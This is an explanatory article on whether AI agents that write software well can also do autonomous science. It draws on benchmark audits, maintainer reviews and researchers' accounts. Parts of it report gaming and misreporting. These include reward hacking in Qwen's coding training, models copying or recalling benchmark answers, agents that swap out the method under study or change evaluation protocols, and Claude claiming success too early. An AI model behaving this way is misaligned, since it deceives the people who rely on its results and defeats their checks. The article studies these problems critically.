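# Has AI mastered coding but not science? The evidence and what would settle the question

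## What the claim says

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build these models, which they first sold as chatbots and now also sell as agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a terminal, a browser or a computing cluster in repeated steps. Given a bug to fix, it reads some files, changes one, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents to delegate to. The harness matters a good deal. In *November Inflection*, for example, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) dates a turning point in programming to November 2025 and credits Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 together with the Claude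 Code harness that ran it.

In 2026 many engineers say that agents write software as well as people do, or better. Many scientists who use the same agents say that the agents cannot do research on their own. Some people hold both views, including the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that Claude Code is revolutionizing programming but AI scientists are still a long way off. A person could also consistently accept either view and reject the other.

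### The coding half

The best-known version comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic. In February 2026, he called coding "largely solved" on Lenny's Podcast. Waydev's *The AI Revolution in Coding Is Here* (2026) attributes the phrase to him, but the transcript at Versolexis prints the sentence under the interviewer's name. This is probably a mistake, because the episode's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, lists Cherny's reasons for believing that coding is "solved" among the topics. Fortune (2026) reported that he also predicted on the podcast that the title "software engineer" would start to go away.

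Cherny's view is much weaker than the slogan. In a later interview, Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Casey Newton raised the usual objection that engineering also takes judgement and taste, and that agents can be quite bad at both. Cherny agreed. He said his full statement was that coding is solved "for the kinds of coding that I do". He works on small, fairly new codebases, and the model still makes mistakes in the huge, complicated ones that some of Anthropic's customers have, including NASA. He also said that typing code used to fill perhaps half of his day, and that he spent the rest talking to users, debugging and planning. Anthropic still hires developers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded Cherny's explanation that someone has to prompt the models, talk to customers and decide what to build next.

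Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 that he thought the industry might be six to twelve months away from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, end to end. That window runs from July 2026 to January 2027. His words are from the World Economic Forum's transcript, and the date is from Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

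Both men work for a company that sells the product they are describing. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, points out that insiders have motives to hype their own tools. Those motives don't make the testimony false, but they are a reason to want better evidence. Programmers outside the large AI companies report similar experiences. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. John Carmack, a veteran game programmer who now runs an AI startup, thinks hand-coding is changing from a necessary skill to a craft that people practise by choice, but says "we aren't there yet". Markus Persson, the creator of Minecraft, calls AI-assisted coding "an incredibly bad idea". International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Technology Is War's 'Most Important Advantage'*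 reports Carmack's and Persson's remarks.

### Narrow and broad readings

These people mean different things by "coding supremacy," which is best treated as a label for a family of claims that AI outperforms human engineers at software work. Two readings are common.

On the narrow reading, AI outperforms engineers on bounded tasks, where someone has already decided what the program should do and there is some way to check whether it does it. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Tokyo, are close to a pure example. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that in 2025 a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the division where entrants compete for the best score on an open-ended optimization problem. In 2026 OpenAI's system won that division by a wide margin. The next day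 it solved all five problems in the division for exact algorithms, including two that none of the 12 human finalists had solved. Even so, according to the article, human programmers aren't obsolete. One possible reason is that the organizers give every entrant a complete problem statement and a scoring rule, which working engineers often have to find out or invent.

The broad reading is that AI outperforms engineers at the whole job, which includes learning what the customer needs, designing something that other people can maintain for years, and knowing when to stop and ask. MIT's *Can AI really code?* reports that, in researchers' view, models in 2025 struggled with codebases of millions of lines, made poor use of debuggers and similar tools, and had no good way to signal which parts of their output deserved a second look. Models have improved a lot since then, so these findings are dated,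 but the description of the job still holds.

Cherny's qualified claim is narrow and also depends on the size of the codebase. Amodei's forecast is broad because "end to end" covers every part of the work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has the strictest version of the claim. Its "automated coder" could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Its "superhuman coder" matches the company's best engineer on any coding task that comes up in AI research, works much faster, and costs little enough that the company can run many copies. Even this second definition covers only the implementation of experiments, so a system could meet it without being able to come up with research ideas or decide which ones to pursue.

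### The science half

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, is enthusiastic about AI, so his reservations are useful evidence here. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post that Anthropic published on 1 October, recommends looking for problems that suit the models' strengths. His own attempts produced connections to many other fields, but these were often technically correct and scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work toward questions their fields cared about. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the post, Schwartz finds that Claude claims success too early and can't be trusted to judge what is interesting, so he supplies the "taste" himself. A second NDTV Profit article, *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*, paraphrases him as saying that current language models are not autonomous scientists. He had already written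 in *Vibe physics* in March that "AI is not doing end-to-end science yet".

The "yet" in that sentence matters because people who agree about the present disagree about why. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that coming up with a question or hypothesis is much harder than solving an existing problem, and that "one or two missing ingredients" may stand in the way, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Lee suspects that the fix may require rethinking how today's models are built. The sociologist of science Harry Collins makes a much stronger claim in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules fixed, but argues that frontier science requires membership of a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. Tests of current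 systems can directly check what Schwartz says. They provide much less evidence about what language models could ever do, although a clear counterexample would weaken a claim that they can never do frontier science.

The AI companies mostly expect the gap to close soon. Amodei said at Davos that his earlier forecast of models at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027 would not be far off, and OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These companies also have a commercial interest in this view. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, a newsletter on AI in research, notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now offer product lines for scientists. Schwartz published his reservations on the website of one of these companies, which makes them somewhat more credible and his optimism somewhat less so.

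### Which parts of research are coding

Suppose a town wants to know whether a later start to the school day would reduce absences. Somebody has to do roughly the following.

| Stage | In the school example | Is it coding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question | Deciding that absences deserve a year of work, and not exam results or traffic | No |
| Forming a hypothesis | Guessing that a later start helps mainly pupils with long journeys, because they miss fewer buses | No |
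| Designing the study | Picking comparison schools, and settling beforehand what result would count against the guess | Hardly, apart from simulations to see how many schools the study needs |
| Running it | Getting the registers from the schools, cleaning the data, computing the difference | Yes, apart from getting the registers |
| Interpreting | Asking whether absences fell because of the timetable or because of a mild flu season | No, though the answer may call for more code |
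| Reporting | Writing up the result and its limits | Only the charts |

Coding makes up most of one stage and a small part of others, though the proportion depends on the field. In machine learning, running an experiment is almost entirely coding, while in a biology laboratory much of it is work with cells and instruments. In either field, an agent could outperform every programmer at the fourth row and still give the town a fast, correct answer to a badly chosen question.

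However, coding a study can involve designing part of it. The program that computes the absence rate has to count a pupil who arrives at noon as either present or absent. That choice takes one line of code, but it affects what the study measures. If the instructions don't mention late arrivals, whoever writes the line makes the choice, perhaps without noticing. So researchers who mean to delegate only the coding are probably delegating some of the design as well.

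### Autonomy over one stage and over all of them

Autonomous science here means research in which an AI system forms the hypothesis, designs the study, carries it out and interprets the result without a human correcting the substance of the work. Telling the agent to check the flu figures counts as such a correction, but restarting a crashed server or paying for the computing does not.

Current use mostly falls short of that, by the users' own choice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. The study is a company's analysis of its own product, and it can't show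 what the agent would have done alone.

Cherny describes a more advanced stage. At a conference in June 2026, he said that in most Claude Code sessions another copy of Claude now does the prompting, and that on many mornings he finds pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that Claude has thought of and tested by itself. Lichtenberg (2026) reports this in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, along with a caution about one of Cherny's showpieces, a rewrite of the JavaScript runtime Bun that took six days instead of an estimated year. The developer who directed the rewrite had created Bun and knew it better than anyone else, so it's hard to say how much of the success belongs to the agent.

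Some scientists use AI in a similar way. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of the brain cancer glioma at the University of California, San Francisco, uses Anthropic's research assistant Claude Science to help with coding, search obscure databases and suggest further analyses. In Mackenzie, *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Francis says that its list of suggestions very often includes his own top three ideas and a couple he hadn't thought of, though some suggestions lead nowhere. The agent therefore contributes to forming hypotheses, which is not a coding stage, but it has no autonomy over that stage because Francis and his team choose which suggestions to pursue.

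A system can be competent at each stage of research and still often fail at a whole project. If it gets through each of the six stages acceptably nine times in ten, its failures are independent, and nothing later repairs them, it completes a sound project with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A scientist who catches the faults between stages can bring that figure close to 100%, so a team with a good supervisor may see an excellent research assistant in a system that would fail nearly half the time unsupervised. The independence assumption is crude. A system that checks its own work would do better than 53%, and one that builds on an early mistake could produce worthless work that looks finished. Either way, a study of a single stage can't show whether a system can complete a whole project.

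### What a test can score

Most of the evidence on either half of the claim comes from tests, many of them benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored by the same rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people.

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score, for example by running tests or measuring an error. "Compute the absence rate for each school from these registers" is such a task. "Find out whether the town should change its timetable" is an open-ended task with no agreed metric, so someone who knows the field must judge whether the work answered the question and whether the question mattered. According to NDTV Profit, Schwartz admits that he can assess Claude's claims in his own area of physics but tends simply to agree with it in unfamiliar ones, and there is little reason to think that other scientists are more resistant.

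Both kinds of test can suffer from contamination, which means that a test's answers are in the model's training data or that the model can find them online. Models learn from public code on GitHub, the main website where programmers share their work. If a benchmark asks for the fix to an old bug in a public project, the fix may be in the model's training data, and an agent with a browser may be able to look it up. A high score could then reflect memory more than skill. The problem is worse for research tasks, because a published paper gives its answer in the abstract. The obvious remedy is to test on questions whose answers nobody has published, which requires finding scientists who have already done the work and are willing to withhold their results for a while.

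## Why coding and science might come apart

If agents can write good software but can't carry out research, the difference needs explaining, because the same models do both jobs, often through the same harness. Research may lack the automatic checks that companies use to train models to code. Research projects are also longer, which gives models more chances to go wrong. Or the models may already have the ability but run in scaffolds that don't bring it out. Science may also depend on things a model can't reach from a terminal, such as instruments, unpublished data and colleagues. These explanations have different implications for how long the gap will last. If the cause is the length of projects, the gap should shrink as models get better at long tasks of any kind, but better models won't close a gap caused by missing instruments until someone supplies them.

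### The 2025 diagnosis

In mid-2025, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, made nearly the opposite complaint to today's. They argued that "AI scientists", meaning systems that go from an idea to a finished paper, already had novel ideas and failed because they couldn't write and run the code to test them. Much of their evidence was benchmark scores. The best agent on SciReplicate-Bench, which asks for working versions of algorithms from published papers, passed the tests on 39% of tasks. PaperBench asks agents to replicate whole machine-learning papers. There, OpenAI's o1 earned 43.4% of the credit for writing code, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned only 1.8% of the credit for getting code to run and 0.7% for matching the published results. (The paper's introduction gives 1.8% as Claude's score on all of PaperBench, but it covers only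 the execution items.)

Zhu and colleagues also used a model to review 28 papers by five AI-scientist systems. The best system's papers averaged 4.63 out of 10, where 6 is acceptable, and the model flagged experimental weaknesses in all 28 papers. This supports their position less than it seems to, because the model also flagged problems with method in 96% of the papers and with novelty in 89%, so its criticisms were hardly specific to implementation. An experiment can also be weak because of poor planning rather than poor implementation.

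Later work mostly points to other problems. In January, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) still listed coding problems among the reasons three of its four autonomous projects failed, but it also listed weak scientific taste. By October, *SciΠvot* (2026) assumed that agents can propose plausible plans and identified the bottleneck as judging which plan deserves weeks of work. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), which covers the physical sciences, describes the bottleneck as moving from writing code to verifying it. These are researchers' diagnoses, not measurements, but if they are right, coding improved much faster than judgement did. The most popular explanation for this difference concerns training.

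### How tests train a coder

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening the behaviour that earns a high score, or reward. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes how it turns public code into this kind of training for Alibaba's Qwen models.

1. A program takes a pull request from GitHub that fixed a reported problem, and separates the lines that fix the bug from the lines that test for it.
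2. It puts the project back to its state before the fix, inside a container (an isolated copy of the software that the project needs).
3. It checks the tests themselves, which have to fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one. If they don't, an agent tries to repair the script that runs them.
4. The model receives a description of the problem and works on it like any coding agent.
5. The script runs the tests. A pass earns the reward and a failure doesn't.
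6. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in successful attempts more likely, and the loop starts again.

Nobody has to read the model's code at any point, so a company can run the loop as often as its computers allow.

The reward is easy to compute, but it's only fairly reliable. Some tests check for things that aren't in the task description, and a few pass only if the code repeats a typo from the original. Models also learn to pass tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In about 4% of attempts on the Qwen Team's training data, the model retrieved a copy of the solution, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team then added an automatic judge of task quality and a monitor for cheating. On three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the share of problems the model solved by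 cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Most of the town's study of school start times has nothing like step 5, because a program can score the absence rates but not the interpretation or the choice of question.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that a field's difficulty for AI depends on how hard it is to get feedback on errors and how complete that feedback is. In mathematics, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) returns a result within seconds. In the search for new materials, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result. Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to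 learn a skill. A single machine could finish them in about a week if each were a one-minute test run, but a single laboratory would need 2,500 years if each were a three-month synthesis.

Developers can try to replace the missing test with a model of what scientists value. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses feedback from the research community as the reward. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. Existing automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and reached the consistency of human peer reviewers.

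So some judgement seems trainable. But the reward is now scientists' opinion of untested ideas, and the same study found that scientists favour ideas that resemble their own. A model trained hard on this reward could get very good at proposing ideas that scientists like without getting better at finding things out.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind describes a more extreme case, in which an AI has almost no error to learn from. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he points out that Newton's physics fitted the data extremely well when Einstein was working on general relativity. Astronomers had explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by imagining an extra planet, and Zahavy thinks an AI built to reduce error would have done the same. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's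 assumptions. His argument is about scientific revolutions, so it may not apply to most research.

If verifiability explains the gap, agents should do better on work that a program can score, whether or not that work is coding. They should be strong in mathematics and weak in the parts of software that tests miss, such as whether anyone can maintain the code in five years. In Huxiu's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), Zhang Zheng of the University of Hong Kong similarly expects the research loop to be automated first in computing and mathematics, because machines can check the results. If agents did badly even on research with quick automatic scores, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

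### Producing research and checking it

The Qwen Team thinks that coding agents have made it easier to produce a complicated program than to establish that it does what its user wanted, the reverse of a sudoku, which is hard to solve and easy to check. The same goes for research papers. An agent can write one in hours, but it may rest on a weak baseline, an invented citation or the one good result out of fifty tries.

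Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at what a reviewer could inspect for 24 automated research systems, most of them in computing. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (settings that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (logs of what it did) needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that their findings were new. Nine systems ran a closed loop, in which results feed into the next round. Seven of those loops were mechanical reruns, and for an eighth the only evidence of validation was the developers' word. The ninth had external validation, but that system predates language-model agents.

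The figures for novelty checks and autonomy are rough, because a second reader agreed with the first less often on those than on released files. They also measure what has been disclosed, so some of these systems may do sound work that outsiders can't confirm.

Asking a model to check its own work doesn't obviously help. The survey by Ding and colleagues cites ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones. GPT-4 is very old, but the survey's clearest successes, such as the mathematical program-search system FunSearch, all use something other than the model to judge results. Where no such checker exists, people have to check the results, and *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* warns that they may trust the agent so much that they don't validate its results, or so little that they don't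 submit good ones.

### How errors add up

The length of research projects could produce the same gap even if research were no different in kind from coding. The earlier calculation for the six stages of research assumed that any uncorrected failure ruins the project. Under the same assumption, a project of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 steps, the probability falls to about 0.6%.

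Error correction greatly improves the odds of finishing. If the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes before moving on, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05*c*. An agent that catches half of its mistakes finishes 60% of 20-step projects, and one that catches 80% finishes 82%. The second agent would finish 37% of 100-step projects, about the same share as an agent without correction finishes of 20-step projects.

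Corrections can do damage too. If an agent that catches 80% of its mistakes also breaks 2% of its correct steps by trying to fix them, its success rate over 20 steps drops from 82% to 56%. Trehan and Chopra saw something like this when they had agents running on 2025 models attempt machine-learning papers. In one project, a training run hit computing limits with 1% of its steps complete, and the coding agent replaced the method under study with a simpler one. Such drift was a main cause of failure in all three projects that failed. Agents also forgot earlier settings and made up new ones. However, the researchers stopped most failed experiments before the agent responsible for revisions could step in, so the study is weak evidence of how often agents would have recovered. It also covered only four projects.

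Coding agents can catch many of their mistakes with little effort because a crash or a failed test exposes them within seconds, whereas a badly chosen comparison school produces no error message. To that extent, the length explanation is a version of the verifiability explanation in which the checks help during the project instead of during training.

To separate the effect of task length from that of subject, researchers need to compare coding and research tasks of equal length. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. If only length matters, a model that can handle eight-hour coding tasks should handle eight-hour research tasks about as well. A scientist may also need only minutes to choose between two experiments, and *SciΠvot* tests judgement in such decisions. If models choose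 badly there, the length of the project can't be the reason.

### Drawing out what the model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Schwartz, the Harvard physicist, blames part of the trouble on an "impedance mismatch", a physics term for two systems that each work well but fit together badly. According to NDTV Profit, he thinks treating a language model like a human collaborator isn't the best way to bring out its scientific strengths. The connections to other fields that Claude found for him came from a toolkit he built for exact calculations. Specialists still had to steer Claude, so the better tools improved its calculations more than its judgement.

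*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can execute code, inspect what happened and leave the program in place as a record of its progress. Scaffolds might therefore suit programmers first. Research leaves a much patchier record, and a team's reason for dropping a hypothesis may not be in any file.

The main evidence against the elicitation explanation is a result by Ríos-García and colleagues that Bisht and colleagues cite. The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success at scientific tasks, and the scaffold for 1.5%. This suggests that swapping the model matters far more than swapping the scaffold. But if the scaffolds they compared were all similar, the choice of scaffold would explain little of the variance even if a much better one were possible.

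A better scaffold can also bring in human judgement. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents do the implementation while people specify the task, the evaluators and a rubric for each stage. General advice in a rubric, such as "run a control", is harmless. But if an expert uses it to describe a good experiment for the particular question, the expert has done some of the science. Even with such a specification, the system changed the evaluation protocol in some of its runs.

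If elicitation explains the gap between coding and science, the same model should do much better research in a better scaffold that contains no hints about the answer. This explanation is hard to refute because someone can always say that a better prompt exists. A fair test would fix in advance how much effort goes into finding one.

### Instruments, failed experiments and colleagues

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) examines what would still limit progress if AI became better than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. In the school study, one limit would be access to the registers, because AI could not reason its way to their contents if the schools refused to share them.

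Models lack some information that scientists have but don't publish. Bisht and colleagues point out that journals favour successes, so a model trained on the literature rarely learns which recipes failed or which measurements mislead. They cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on a laboratory's unpublished failures. The experiments it selected then did better than those chosen by experienced chemists, which gives some support to the view that the problem is access to existing information.

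Missing instruments can't be the whole explanation, however. Trehan and Chopra chose machine learning because its experiments are entirely digital, and three of their four projects still failed.

Collins thinks colleagues matter most, because he sees intelligence as belonging to groups more than to brains. No individual controls how English changes, and people learn it by living among its speakers. He thinks a science works the same way. When researchers find something unforeseen, they have to agree on what to look for, what to call it and what counts as a result. They do this largely by talking, and write the account later. A model that learns from written accounts therefore misses the stage at which the discovery takes shape.

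Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of early builders of one kind of carbon dioxide laser who worked from circuit diagrams and naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench. Their lasers didn't work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. Researchers only later explained the difference by the lead's inductance. Before then, a model could have read every published diagram and still built a laser that didn't work.

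Collins and Thorne's other main example is weaker. Gravitational-wave physicists dismissed a professionally written fringe paper without studying it, which they attribute to the physicists' tacit knowledge. But a program could look up several of the facts the physicists relied on, such as the unfamiliar journal and the author's few achievements. Collins and Thorne reply that statistical filters of this kind would rule out all innovation. The physicists' own filter has a similar problem, and one of them mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

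Collins's exception for closed domains covers protein folding, and even discoveries that people could never have made. An AI proof of an old conjecture therefore doesn't refute him. But anyone can call a field closed after a machine has succeeded in it, so the argument is testable only if someone says beforehand which fields are open. The exception may also be large. Collins counts molecular biology as closed because its scientists no longer disagree about the entities and relationships they study. He and Thorne think such fields may be a growing share of science.

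The argument applies less clearly to agents that work with human scientists. The introduction to Collins's essay rules out genuine discovery by an AI that has no involvement with practising scientists, but the agent that suggests analyses to Stephen Francis's glioma laboratory has some. Collins and Thorne count email and texting between people who know each other as conversation, and a laboratory could let an agent read those messages. They also imagine placing a model in an expert community to learn as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, although they say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) describes a modest step in that direction, a system that records how scientists intervene during research, for example by questioning an assumption or changing strategy, and turns those interventions into training data.

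By Collins and Thorne's own account, then, "never" is too strong, and their remaining claim is about what models currently lack. But a discovery by a team of humans and AI wouldn't necessarily show that AI can do science autonomously.

Reinforcement learning is another problem for Collins and Thorne, who say that language models depend at base on the statistics of written text. A model that practises against tests also learns from what happens when its code runs. This weakens their argument much more for coding and mathematics than for fields in which only colleagues can say whether a result is interesting. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* urges developers to build AI that helps devise new conceptual vocabularies. Collins would be wrong if an agent with only the published literature coined a concept that specialists in an unsettled field then adopted.

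All four explanations could be partly true. The table lists predictions that would help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Prediction | Study that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiability | Agents do well at research that a program can score and badly at software work that no test covers | Compare scorable and unscorable tasks in both coding and research |
| Length | The gap disappears when coding and research tasks take a skilled person equally long | Match coding and research tasks for human time, including very short research decisions |
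| Elicitation | The same model does much better research in a better scaffold that gives no hints | Run one model in several very different scaffolds on the same unpublished questions |
| Access | The same agent improves sharply once it has a group's instruments, failed experiments and conversations | Give agents the same question with and without the group's resources |

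## Tests of software engineering

If companies train coding agents on tasks that a program can score, the agents should do especially well on benchmarks scored the same way. SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects, is one such benchmark, and until early 2026 AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. The scores became very high, but it is less clear what they measured, because flawed tests lowered them and memorized answers raised them.

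### How a SWE-bench problem works

Each problem starts from a bug that developers have already fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the project's code as it stood before the fix and the bug report (the "issue"). It has to write a set of changes to the code (a "patch") without seeing the developers' own patch (the "gold patch") or the tests that will decide its score.

One of the problems comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. Django checks each name against a pattern that ends in a dollar sign, and in Python a dollar sign matches either at the end of the text or just before a final line break. The gold patch replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

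The benchmark's software scores a model's patch by applying it to the repository and running two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the username problem, such a test could check that Django refuses a name ending in a line break. Tests in the second set passed before the fix and should still pass, so a model can't succeed by refusing every name. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

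SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, and some of its issues were too vague to act on, so OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. At face value, agents could fix four out of five real bugs. This is evidence for the narrow reading of coding supremacy, although the score includes no comparison with human engineers on the same terms. It provides little evidence about the broad reading, because someone had already found each bug, described it and decided it was worth fixing.

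### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models or the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

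In most of the flawed problems, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One problem is to improve Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model that writes a correct function under another name fails. Other tests checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. A patch to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the benchmark's description covered only one.

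OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that always wrote correct code and couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score no more than about 84%, which the best models were already close to.

They could also have come close by remembering answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they knew. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identification number of the username problem and recited the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from another project's code. This probing shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how often they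 relied on them during a normal test.

Memory is especially useful on flawed problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the total gain of the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't claim that memory accounts for all 31, but differences of a few points between models clearly no longer meant much. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

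### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a data company, built a similar test called SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified and typically require the model to add a feature without breaking anything else. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

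OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and in July 2026 it withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and that review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Many of the faults were familiar from SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that demanded details missing from the instructions. Some tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete feature could pass, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

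The engineers' figures imply that about 25% of the tasks were broken in ways that tend to make good solutions fail. If good solutions always failed on those tasks, nobody could honestly score above about 75%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. So models must have passed some of them anyway. They may have guessed what the tests required, which is a skill but not a very useful one, or they may have found the answers somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes).

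The increase is still evidence of improvement. Even if the best model passed every task that the engineers called broken, and none of those passes should count, it passed sound tasks worth 46% of the benchmark. That is about twice the total score of the best model eight months earlier. Unless copying was very common or the audit missed many broken tasks, agents got much better at writing features to a specification. This supports the narrow reading's claim about where coding is heading, but the 80.3% score isn't a reliable estimate of how many features an agent can deliver.

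### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy the maintainers, who read proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the official version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to decide whether they would merge patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the others on the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 problems without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

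Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also mixed in 47 gold patches, which these projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. The patches that didn't fix the bug matter even for the narrow reading, because they passed the tests without working.

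The models in the study ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and the reasons for rejection changed along the way. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved code quality. METR also found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this result weak. If only the leading model at each date is counted, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error. So the study doesn't establish that agents are improving more slowly at satisfying maintainers than at passing tests.

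The comparison with people is also unfair to the agents. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and the gold patches had already been through that process. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. On the other hand, the maintainers helped the agents by ignoring the usual requirement that a patch include tests. The gold patches also changed only about 17 lines on average, and larger changes give an agent more opportunities to write code that works but that nobody wants to maintain.

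METR's results and OpenAI's audit can both be right, because they examined different things. METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the automatic tests on 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem, whereas OpenAI found unfair tests in most of the problems it audited. But OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and its engineers asked whether the tests could reject any correct solution. The maintainers applied a stricter standard and judged only patches that agents had written, so they would miss an unfair test if no agent had written a good patch for it to reject.

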